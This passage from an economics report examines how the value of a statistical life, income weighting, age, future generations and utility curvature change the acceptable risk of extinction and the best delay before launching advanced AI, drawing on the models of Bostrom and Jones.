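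Replacing 2.5 per cent with 0.76 per cent lowers the risk at which to launch from 19 per cent to 6 per cent, again with safety progress of 10 per cent a year. From an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 11 years (own calculations). The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, the change to 0.76 per cent has a much larger effect than discounting at 3 per cent, which raises the same delay to 2.6 years.

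Bostrom's more elaborate models drop the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. He expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. The easy gains run out after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build the system quickly, sometimes sooner than would happen by default, and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

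In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at first, and developers test the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk. Launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing is then better than fixing a launch date in advance. This usually means a launch within a year or two, unless the system starts out very dangerous. These short pauses also depend on the 1-in-40 death rate, so they too may be too short.

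Progress in ordinary medicine would lengthen the delays. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, developed without superintelligence, that would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting under 10 years does now.

All of these models count only people who are alive today. Several readers objected that this assumption nearly settles the answer, since it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. One reader reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11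 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Correcting the death rate changed the results by about as much. Someone deciding whether to delay AI would therefore learn more from working out whose lives count, how fast safety research is going and how many years AI would add than from choosing between the US value and a global one.

### Rankings and dollar totals

Changing the value of life also doesn't change the ranking of options that differ only in deaths, as long as both kinds of death have the same price. For example, this report's own calculations compare three hypothetical policies, assuming that AI would avert all ordinary deaths once launched.

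| Policy | Deaths while waiting | Expected catastrophe deaths | Total | Total at $10 million per life | Total at $1 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now at 3% risk | 0 | 246 million | 246 million | $2,460 trillion | $246 trillion |
| Wait one year, launch at 2% | 62 million | 164 million | 226 million | $2,260 trillion | $226 trillion |
| Wait three years, launch at 1% | 186 million | 82 million | 268 million | $2,680 trillion | $268 trillion |

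At either price, waiting one year is best, launching now is second best and waiting three years is worst. This order would be the same at any other positive value, including an equity-weighted one, as long as the same value applied to every death in the table. Weights that differ from person to person can change the order, and Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch.

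The dollar totals and the differences between them do change. Waiting one year instead of launching now saves 20 million lives in expectation, which is worth $200 trillion at $10 million per life and $20 trillion at $1 million. If only deaths count, waiting is better at either value. But if the wait also cost the world $100 trillion in lost consumption, it would be better only at $10 million per life.

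## When does the value of life fail to cancel?

The value of life, V, cancels only if the same V applies to averted deaths and catastrophe deaths. In a model of the whole world, V is an average over people who differ in income, age and many other characteristics. The people who gain most from AI-driven medicine may differ in these ways from the people a catastrophe would kill. If they do, the model's result depends on how it values different lives.

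### When some people gain more than others

In a hypothetical world, 1 billion rich people each consume $40,000 a year and 7 billion poor people each consume $4,000. At an income elasticity of 1, a rich person's remaining life is worth $6 million and a poor person's is worth $0.6 million, which is 150 years of consumption for both. AI-driven medicine reaches the rich more fully, so it adds 10 per cent to the value of their lives and only 2 per cent to the value of poor people's lives. A catastrophe would kill everyone. All figures are this report's own calculations.

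| | One value for everyone ($6 million) | Income-scaled values |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the rich | $600 trillion | $600 trillion |
| Gain to the poor | $840 trillion | $84 trillion |
| Total gain | $1,440 trillion | $684 trillion |
| Value of all lives at stake | $48,000 trillion | $10,200 trillion |
| Gain as a share of what is at stake | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| Risk cutoff | 2.9% | 6.3% |

Scaling the value of life by income more than doubles the cutoff, because it cuts the gain by about half but the value at stake by almost four fifths. The value at stake falls more because scaling lowers the value of poor people's lives. The poor make up 88 per cent of the people a catastrophe would kill but receive only 58 per cent of the gain when all lives have the same value.

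The proportional gain for the whole world is a weighted average of the gains to the two groups:

a = (rich share of total life value × 10%) + (poor share of total life value × 2%).

The rich have 12.5 per cent of the total value if every life is valued equally, and 59 per cent if values scale with income. Doubling or halving every value changes neither share, so the level of the US figure still cancels. The income elasticity still matters, because the cutoff is 4.3 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 7.9 per cent at 1.5.

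Whatever the weights, the cutoff stays within the range set by the two groups. A poor person deciding only for themselves would accept a risk of up to 2.0 per cent, and a rich person up to 9.1 per cent. If AI added the same percentage to everyone's life, the two figures would be equal and every valuation method would give the same answer.

Income scaling can also lower the cutoff. If the poor gained 10 per cent and the rich 2 per cent, the cutoff would be 8.3 per cent with one value for everyone and 5.0 per cent with income-scaled values. Bostrom thinks the worse off have more to gain. He notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but people there still have fewer years left on average. If everyone could get a treatment that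 gave them the same long life, it would therefore add a slightly larger percentage to poor people's lives. Whether income scaling raises or lowers the cutoff depends on access to the treatment, which none of these models predicts.

An average can also hide a conflict between the groups. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. Adopting AI then raises the expected value of a rich person's life by 4.5 per cent, or $270,000, and lowers that of a poor person's life by 3.1 per cent, or $18,600. Adoption raises the income-scaled total, although seven out of eight people expect to lose. The rich could compensate the poor with about half of their gain. Without compensation, most of the people exposed to the gamble should refuse it, even though it raises the total.

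Age divides people in a similar way. If medicine added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would accept only up to 25 per cent (own calculations). Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people.

### Years gained and years lost

AI-driven medicine would mostly save old people, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Valuing each year of life, instead of using one value for all ages, accounts for this difference. At $250,000 a year, 10 years gained through medicine are worth $2.5 million, and 40 years lost in a catastrophe are worth $10 million.

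This choice mattered in the COVID-19 pandemic because most of the deaths were among people over 65. In *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020) used the ages of Americans who died to value their deaths under three rules. One value for all ages gave $10.6 million per death, a constant value per life-year gave $4.5 million, and a value that peaks in middle age gave $8.5 million. They judged these differences large enough to alter the conclusions of well-known studies of social distancing.

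The table repeats the earlier calculation for a one-year delay under each of these rules, again assuming that AI would avert all 62 million ordinary deaths a year (own calculations). The last two rows also rely on the rough assumptions that ordinary deaths have the same age pattern as US COVID-19 deaths and that the average catastrophe victim's life is worth $10.6 million.

| Pricing rule | Averted death | Catastrophe death | Break-even cut in risk |
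|---|---|---|---|
| Per life | $10 million | $10 million | 0.76 points |
| Per year, 10 years against 40 | $2.5 million | $10 million | 0.19 points |
| The same, discounted at 3% | $3.7 million | $10 million | 0.28 points |
| COVID-19 ages, constant value per year | $4.5 million | $10.6 million | 0.32 points |
| COVID-19 ages, value peaks in middle age | $8.5 million | $10.6 million | 0.61 points |

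Discounting narrows the gap because the extra years a catastrophe victim loses are mostly far in the future. The results differ only because the rules set different relative values for old and young lives.

The mixed evidence on age does not settle which rule is right. According to Robinson's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), the right value for people over 65 is very uncertain, while values for children may be up to twice those for middle-aged adults. The rules also give very different values for infants. Robinson and colleagues put the death of a baby under one at $13.9 million with a constant value per life-year and at $5.4 million with a value that peaks in middle age.

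Some people think years beyond a normal lifespan add little to a life, even if those years are healthy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and says it would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it now, but that successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value their time highly even when they are ill, but it is weaker evidence about the value of a second century of life, because the patients were asked about only one year.

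Another risk is that a modeller takes the two prices from different sources. Health economists often judge treatments by their cost per year of healthy life, while regulators price deaths with the VSL. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses both methods to value a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a global catastrophe. The benefit to Americans is $646 billion at $7 million per life and $412 billion at $100,000 per year of life.

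They estimate that Americans have 14.6 billion years of life to lose, or about 44 each (own calculation). At $100,000 a year, that is $4.4 million per person, and this lower figure explains the difference between the two results. The $100,000 is an update of a $50,000 threshold that researchers have cited since the 1990s. Shulman and Thornley note that the threshold has no particular ethical significance and that more principled estimates are higher.

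Using the health threshold for AI's medical benefits and the VSL for catastrophe deaths would value 10 extra years of life at $1 million and a catastrophe death at $10 million. With the same medical benefits and the same catastrophe, the break-even cut in risk would fall to 0.08 points, less than half of the 0.19 points that result from using $250,000 a year for both (own calculation).

How people die could also justify placing different values on preventing their deaths. Shulman and Thornley report that EPA and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accidental ones, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. They suggest extending this to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics, which would raise the estimated cost of a catastrophe. But AI-driven medicine would avert many cancer deaths, so the same argument also raises the estimated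 benefits of AI.

### Is extinction as bad as the sum of individual deaths?

All these calculations take a value measured from small risks and apply it to the death of everyone. EPA warns against using the VSL for certain death. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) give the same warning and extend it to any large chance of death. They suggest that people might pay much more than the VSL in such cases. However, they also cite an estimate from health spending data that puts the VSL at $8.4 million and the payment to avoid certain death at only $447,000. The payment is so much lower because people can't pay more than they have.

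The VSL also gives strange results when multiplied by a whole population. At $10 million each, 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, which is about 118 years of US output at Jones's figure of $85,000 per person (own calculation). The total is useful for scoring outcomes but not as a budget, since no country could pay it.

Martin and Pindyck partly avoid these problems by using the VSL only to set how much utility a death destroys. In their model, the loss of utility is proportional to the number of deaths, so killing 10 per cent of people is exactly twice as bad as killing 5 per cent. But the equivalent fall in everyone's consumption less than doubles. With curvature of 2, it rises from 26 per cent when 5 per cent of people die to 41 per cent when 10 per cent die.

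One defence of using the VSL is that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. That defence does not apply to a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. With a risk that large, people may also care less about keeping their money, since they may not live to spend it. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. If money were worthless to the dead, a 20 per cent risk of dying would raise the VSL by a quarter, and a 50 per cent risk would double it (own calculations). The effect would not by itself favour either side, because people would pay more to reduce any risk of death, including the risk from cancer.

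For a selfish person, a 1 per cent chance of dying in an extinction is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of dying alone. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show this formally in *The Paradox of Doom*, where a selfish person discounts the future by the total risk of dying, regardless of how much of it comes from extinction. The cancellation holds for a selfish person if they compare the two risks directly and don't price one of them with a VSL estimated from small risks.

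A society may see extinction differently, as Jones concedes. To include the difference, let k be the loss from extinction divided by the sum of the individual losses. AI brings a gain of a × V with probability 1 − δ and a loss of k × V with probability δ, so the cutoff becomes

δ* = a / (a + k).

Setting k to 1 gives the formula from the previous section. For an AI that doubles everyone's remaining life, the cutoff falls from 50 per cent when k is 1 to 33 per cent when k is 2 and 9 per cent when k is 10 (own calculations).

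V still cancels if the extra loss is a multiple of the lives lost, but not if it is a fixed sum, such as a price on the survival of human culture. Suppose a government puts that price at $10,000 trillion. If it also values each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at the US figure of $10 million, k is 1.12 and the cutoff is 47 per cent. At the income-scaled global average of $1.6 million, k is 1.76 and the cutoff is 36 per cent (own calculations). The choice between the US and global values therefore changes the cutoff even though the model contains no consumption gains.

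It is hard to know what k should be. Chevalier considers whether the public sees extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, which would fit how little governments spend on asteroid defence. She also suggests that they spend little because people struggle to judge very small probabilities, which seems at least as likely. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many respondents, then, seem to see extinction as uniquely bad because of the future it would prevent.

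### Future generations

The simplest way to include future people is to add their lives to what a catastrophe would destroy. Jones does this in his 2025 paper and finds that including one future generation as large as the present population nearly doubles the best level of spending on safety. He counts each future life as worth twice an average person's remaining life, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. This raises k to 3, which lowers the cutoff for an AI that doubles the lives of people alive today from 50 to 25 per cent (own calculation).

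The cutoff also depends on whether the value of life rises with income. US agencies raise the VSL as Americans get richer, and at 2 per cent growth incomes double in 35 years. If the value of a life doubled too, k would be 5 and the cutoff would fall to 17 per cent (own calculation). The cutoff would stay at 25 per cent if one value applied to all people at all times.

These results assume that future people lose everything in a catastrophe but gain nothing from a success. If AI doubled their lives too, the gain would triple along with the loss, and the cutoff would return to 50 per cent. Including future generations lowers the cutoff when the calculation counts mainly what they would lose in a catastrophe.

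Many people would leave future generations out altogether. Shulman and Thornley say that many reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those generations never existed. They add that a government acting on this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

Jones's 2023 paper includes future people on both sides. He gives the future more weight by lowering r, the discount rate minus the birth rate, from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. The table shows his cutoffs for an AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption.

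| Curvature (γ) | Mortality unchanged, r = 1% | Mortality unchanged, r = −0.45% | Mortality halved, r = 1% | Mortality halved, r = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

If AI only raises consumption, caring more about the future lowers the cutoff. Ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway, so they would gain little from AI compared with what they would lose from extinction. But if AI also halves mortality, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, caring more about the future raises the cutoff above 90 per cent.

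The second result depends on Jones's assumption of a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality permanently raises population growth by 0.5 percentage points a year. Suppose the birth rate is 1 per cent and the discount rate 0.55 per cent, which gives Jones's r of −0.45 per cent. Without AI, births match deaths and the population stays at 8.2 billion. With AI, it reaches about 1.2 trillion after 1,000 years, and 61 per cent of the total welfare in the model comes after that date (own calculations). Most of the planner's gain from adopting AI therefore comes from people who would not exist without it, rather than from longer lives for people who would exist anyway.

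The next table keeps the same mortality and discount rates, holds consumption constant and varies only the response of births (own calculations).

| When mortality halves | Population in the long run | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Births per person stay the same | Grows 0.5% a year for ever | 91% |
| Births per year stay the same | Doubles, then stops growing | 32% |
| Births fall to match deaths | Stays the same | 0% |

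Jones argues that the constant birth rate is not important, citing the earlier example with a fixed number of births a year and a cutoff of 50 per cent. That example shows that the cutoff can be large without endless growth, but it leaves out discounting. Discounting at even 0.55 per cent a year reduces the cutoff to 32 per cent.

The cutoff in the last row is zero because Jones's planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each moment, regardless of who they are. Halving mortality greatly benefits the people who live longer, but in a population of fixed size, each extra year for an existing person replaces a year in the life of someone who would otherwise have been born. Growiec and Prettner reach the same conclusion by a different argument. When births replace deaths one for one, individual mortality drops out of the planner's discount rate and only the risk of extinction remains.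 Ordinary deaths and extinction are then no longer "in the same units", as Jones puts it, because births can make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction. If the AI also delivers infinite consumption, the cutoff in the last row rises to 3.1 per cent for γ = 2, the same as if mortality had not changed (own calculation).

A planner might also give population growth only partial weight. Growiec and Prettner represent this weight with a parameter, θ, which runs from 0 (only average wellbeing matters) to 1 (total wellbeing matters). Jones's planner has θ = 1. Using θ = 0.5 in the first row of the table lowers the cutoff from 91 to 45 per cent, and θ = 0 lowers it to zero (own calculations).

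The 91 per cent cutoff also holds only if humanity survives for a very long time after AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner show that a yearly risk of extinction acts like a higher discount rate. If other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, with or without AI, the cutoff would fall from 91 to 77 per cent (own calculation). A successful AI might reduce those dangers, which would push the cutoff back up.

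## Which conclusions change once consumption gains are counted?

Suppose that AI also makes everyone who survives its arrival richer, and let G be the dollar value of the extra goods and services to each survivor. As before, V is the value of a person's remaining life without AI, and a is the proportion by which AI-driven medicine raises it. Adopting AI is now worthwhile if

(1 − δ) × [V × (1 + a) + G] > V.

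Dividing both sides by V gives the risk cutoff:

δ* = (a + G/V) / (1 + a + G/V).

The value of a life, V, no longer cancels, but it affects the cutoff only through the ratio of the consumption gain to the value of a life, G/V. If an AI has no medical benefits but gives each survivor $1 million worth of extra consumption, and a life is worth $10 million, G/V is 0.1 and the cutoff is 9.1 per cent. If a life is worth $5 million and the gain is the same, the cutoff rises to 16.7 per cent. If the gain is also halved, to $500,000, the cutoff returns to 9.1 per cent (own calculations).

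If a modeller switches from the US to a country with half the income and uses an income elasticity of 1, the value of a life falls by half, and so does the dollar value of any given percentage rise in consumption. Because both fall by the same proportion, a consistent switch from the US value to income-scaled values can leave the cutoff unchanged. The cutoff changes if the modeller starts from a different US estimate, uses an elasticity other than 1, or takes the value of life from one group of people and the consumption gain from another.

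Halving V alone raises the cutoff by less if AI also brings medical benefits. If those benefits add a quarter to the value of everyone's remaining life, the cutoff rises from 25.9 to 31.0 per cent, compared with 9.1 to 16.7 per cent without them (own calculations).

### Jones's simple model

Jones's 2023 paper contains two models. In the simple one, a planner chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a constant risk of extinction, δ, each year. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. The planner maximises the probability of survival times the utility of the higher consumption:

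e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they don't affect the best T. Running the AI longer is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is at most g, where v(c) is the life-value ratio at the consumption level reached so far. This ratio rises as people get richer, so the planner eventually stops.

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 2 per cent a year, the planner uses the AI only if the ratio is below 5. At Jones's ratio of 6, the planner never starts. At a ratio of 4, the planner goes ahead because the risk is as bad as losing 8 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gained from growth. With log utility, the AI then runs for 10 years, consumption rises 2.7-fold and the total risk of extinction is 18 per cent. With γ = 2, it runs for less than two years and the total risk is 3.6 per cent (own calculations).

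Official US values of life fall on both sides of this switching point. Dividing Jones's $10 million by 40 years, and then by the $56,000 of annual consumption in his 2025 paper, gives a ratio of 4.5, while the HHS figure of $14.1 million gives 6.3 (own calculations). Two planners who use different US values of life but agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite decisions.

If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the switch is at a ratio of 10. The table shows the total extinction risk the planner accepts in that case. Jones published the row for a ratio of 6, and the other rows are this report's calculations from his model.

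| Life-value ratio today (v) | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 7% |
| 4 | 45% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 18% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jones's best-known result, the 33 per cent, comes from running the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times its present level. By comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent.

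The bottom row is the same for every γ because the decision to start depends only on today's ratio. Curvature determines how quickly the ratio rises after that, and so when to stop. Valuations based on discounted life-years, including Viscusi's labour-market estimates, give ratios of 11 or more, which would rule out using the AI even at a risk of 1 per cent a year.

Jones assumes no growth without AI, which makes AI look more beneficial. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year outside the period when the AI is running. In the case where this matters most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner no longer starts the AI. The effect is modest in most other cases.

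### Jones's full model

The second model includes ordinary growth, lower mortality and a different choice. The planner either adopts AI permanently, accepting a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. With today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person alive today is

W(g, m) = ū / (r + m) − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + m + (γ − 1) × g)],

where m is annual mortality, g is the growth rate of consumption and r is the discount rate minus the birth rate. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were always at the ceiling of the utility function, ū. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which gets smaller the faster consumption grows. The cutoff is again one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

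For γ = 2, the ceiling is 7. Jones sets r at 1 per cent, mortality at 1 per cent and ordinary growth at 2 per cent, so welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the subtracted term falls from 25 to 8.3 and welfare rises to 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

If AI also halves mortality, the first term becomes 7/0.015, or 466.7. Welfare rises to 458, and the cutoff is 29.0 per cent. Faster growth can add at most 25 to welfare, by eliminating the shortfall, while halving mortality adds more than 100 to the first term. Jones's published cutoffs for 10 per cent growth show the same pattern.

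| Curvature (γ) | Growth alone | Growth with halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even faster growth has little effect on the cutoff when γ is 2 or 3. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises it only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says growth of 10 per cent "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right at γ = 2 but badly wrong near log utility, where infinite consumption raises the cutoff from 35 to 93 per cent.

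All these results use a life-value ratio of 6. The next table varies the ratio and keeps γ at 2. The figures for growth alone and for both benefits at a ratio of 6 come from Jones, and I calculated the rest from his equation.

| Life-value ratio (v) | Growth alone | Halved mortality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8% | 27.1% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 26.2% | 30.7% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
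| 12 | 2.6% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Raising the ratio from 2 to 12 cuts the first column by more than three quarters but the last column by only about a fifth, because most of the last column's cutoff comes from comparing deaths caused with deaths prevented. As the ratio grows without limit, the effect of consumption disappears and the last column approaches 25 per cent, the cutoff for halved mortality with constant consumption.

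The table also shows which decisions depend on the value of life. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5 per cent. If AI only raises growth, a planner with a ratio of 4 adopts it and a planner with a ratio of 6 refuses. If AI also halves mortality, both adopt it, and they would disagree only if the risk were between 29.0 and 30.7 per cent. People who expect large medical benefits can therefore debate whether to adopt AI without first agreeing on a value of life, unless they think the risk is near 30 per cent.

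This reassurance depends on Jones's treatment of births. If births fell to match deaths, the planner would not count lower mortality as a benefit, as the previous section explained. The cutoffs would then be those in the "growth alone" column, where the ratio matters most.

Jones has since quoted lower cutoffs for growth alone. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he gives 2 per cent for γ = 2 and 0.5 per cent for γ = 3. If mortality also halves, the cutoff for γ = 3 rises to 25 per cent. His slides for a talk the following month, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), contain similar numbers.

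A change in discounting probably explains the difference. Houlden's summary describes a version of the full model in which the planner discounts each new generation at one rate and individuals discount their own future years at another. With both rates at 1 per cent and a constant number of births, that version gives 2.2 per cent for γ = 2, 0.5 per cent for γ = 3, and 25.4 per cent for γ = 3 with halved mortality (own calculations). These match the figures in the talk.

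The cutoffs for growth alone are lower in this version because more of the welfare lies far in the future. The average year that counts is 150 years away instead of 50, and ordinary growth will have made people rich by then. The life-value ratio has a similar effect in both versions. With γ = 2, raising it from 2 to 12 lowers the newer cutoff from 5.1 to 1.2 per cent for growth alone and from 28.9 to 25.9 per cent with halved mortality (own calculations).

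### US lives and world consumption

Jones takes both parts of his ratio from the same country. He did so again in slides for a May 2026 talk, which compare a $10 million value of life with US output per person. Someone modelling the whole world can easily mismatch the two parts by using the US value of life, because it is the best-known figure, while measuring AI's economic benefits from world output or consumption.

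Average world income is about a sixth of US income, so at an income elasticity of 1, the average life in the world is valued at about a sixth of the US figure. If consumption is in the same proportion, average world consumption is about $6,700 a year. A life-year valued at the US figure of $250,000 is then worth about 36 years of average world consumption, compared with 6 years of US consumption. The table applies each pairing of US or world values of life with US or world consumption to Jones's full model with γ = 2 (own calculations, except for the first row's cutoffs).

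| Value of life | Consumption | Life-value ratio | Growth alone | Growth with halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | US | 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| World average | World average | 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| US | World average | 36 | 0.9% | 25.8% |
| World average | US | 1 | 18.2% | 39.8% |

The first two rows are identical, although the value of a life in the second is only $1.7 million. In the third row, growth of 10 per cent justifies a risk of less than 1 per cent, and adding it to the medical benefits raises the cutoff by less than one percentage point. AI's economic benefits look almost negligible there compared with its effects on survival, mostly because the calculation divides an American value of life by a world average.

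The fourth row contains the opposite error, which overstates people's willingness to accept risk. A modeller could make this error by scaling the value of life down to the world average but taking the consumption gains from a forecast for the US economy.

The third row values every life at $10 million wherever the person lives, which someone might defend on grounds of equality, but it does not treat people's consumption equally. It counts an extra $1,000 as the same benefit to an American as to someone living on $1,000 a year, whose consumption it would double. A ratio of 36 also implies that the average person would find a 1 per cent risk of death as bad as losing 36 per cent of their consumption. Few people with $6,700 a year would pay that much to avoid that risk. A planner who wants to value lives equally for moral reasons should also consider using an equity weight, which counts a poor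 person's dollar for more.

Matching the two averages is enough only at elasticities where the life-value ratio is about the same everywhere. At other elasticities, the ratio differs between rich and poor people, so a single world ratio would hide disagreements between them.

### Does the ratio matter more than curvature?

The life-value ratio and curvature both affect how a planner trades consumption against survival, but they enter the formula at different points. In Jones's full model with γ = 2, G is worth 16.7 years of today's consumption per person, and V is worth 325 years because it includes people not yet born. Changing the life-value ratio to 2 or 12 changes V to 125 or 625 years and leaves G unchanged.

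Curvature (γ) mainly affects G. Raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent is worth 189 years of today's consumption near log utility, but 16.7 years with γ = 2 and 6.1 years with γ = 3, because higher curvature makes extra consumption worth less to people who are already getting richer. V, the value of the life they could lose, falls only from 350 years to 325 and then 317 (own calculations).

The table gives the cutoffs for growth alone at several combinations of the ratio and γ. The three results at a ratio of 6 with γ of 1.01, 2 and 3 are Jones's, and the rest are this report's own calculations.

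| Curvature (γ) | v = 2 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 55.8% | 35.0% | 22.5% |
| 1.5 | 22.2% | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

At a ratio of 6, moving from near-log utility to γ = 3 divides the cutoff by about 18. At γ = 2, raising the ratio from 2 to 12 divides the cutoff by between four and five. Lowering the ratio from 6 to 2 has almost the same effect as lowering γ from 3 to 2.

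This comparison depends on which ranges are plausible for the value of life and for γ. Jones's 2025 simulations vary the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. With his original consumption figure and 40 remaining years, the ratio rises from about 3.1 to 9.4 across that range, and the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 8.4 to 3.3 per cent (own calculations). The range for γ is harder to limit. In the San Francisco talk, Jones says he would never take the one-in-three gamble that log utility supports, and he takes this as evidence that his own γ is above 1. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a 2024 post by the independent blogger harsimony, puts measured values at around 1.5, where the cutoff is 10.3 per cent, twice the result for γ = 2.

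Over these ranges, uncertainty about curvature matters more than uncertainty about the US value of a life. But the mismatch between the US value of a life and world consumption multiplies the ratio by six. This lowers the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 0.9 per cent, a larger reduction than raising γ to 3 produces.

Both choices matter less when the model includes halved mortality. The cutoffs at γ = 3 then range only from 25.8 to 29.0 per cent as the ratio falls from 12 to 2. Near log utility they still range from 46.6 to 72.8 per cent (own calculations), because the consumption gain there is comparable to the medical one.

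SIEPR's article raises the question of whose curvature, γ, should count. Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If they act as though γ were 1 and the public's γ is 2, they would accept any one-time risk up to about 35 per cent for the sake of growth alone, while the public would refuse anything above 5 per cent. This conflict would remain even if both groups agreed on a value of life.

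### How large is the consumption gain?

Jones chose growth of 10 per cent to give AI the benefit of the doubt. His later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), suggests that growth may rise more slowly. It argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do, hold back the whole economy even when AI does the other tasks extremely well. For example, Jones estimates that infinite software would make the US only 2 per cent richer, because software is 2 per cent of output.

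The slides from May 2026 include simulations from a model Jones built with the economist Christopher Tonetti. The growth rates Jones highlights are 2.3 to 3.0 per cent if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and 4.7 to 13.0 per cent if the rapid progress of computer chips spreads to every kind of machine. Entering these rates in the full model, with γ = 2 and a ratio of 6, gives cutoffs of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent in the first case and 3.0 to 5.3 per cent in the second (own calculations). These are high estimates, because the full model assumes that faster growth begins immediately. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

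Consumption also leaves out much of what people value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls models like Jones's indispensable but objects that consumption, total utility or survival alone can't describe a good life after highly capable AI arrives. Jones accepts part of this. In the San Francisco talk, he says that output per person in France is about two thirds of the US level, but that counting leisure, life expectancy and equality brings the two countries close together. G would be larger than the rise in consumption if AI gave people more free time, and smaller if it took away work they found meaningful.

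### The cost of delay

Counting consumption also makes it harder to justify delaying AI. When only deaths count, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points if AI could avert all ordinary deaths. Let L be the value of the consumption each person loses because of the delay. The break-even reduction becomes

Δ = f × D / N + L / V.

The first term is the old result, where f is the share of ordinary deaths AI could avert and D/N is the world's annual death rate. The value of life appears only in the second term.

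In Jones's full model with γ = 2 and unchanged mortality, each person loses about 0.65 years of today's consumption if the faster growth starts a year later. The loss is about 4.0 years with log utility and 0.35 years with γ = 3. A life valued at $10 million is worth 250 years of US consumption, or 1,500 years if the modeller combines the US value of life with world-average consumption. The table gives the break-even reduction in risk for both cases, with f = 1 (own calculations).

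| Curvature (γ) | Lives and consumption from the same population | US lives, world consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

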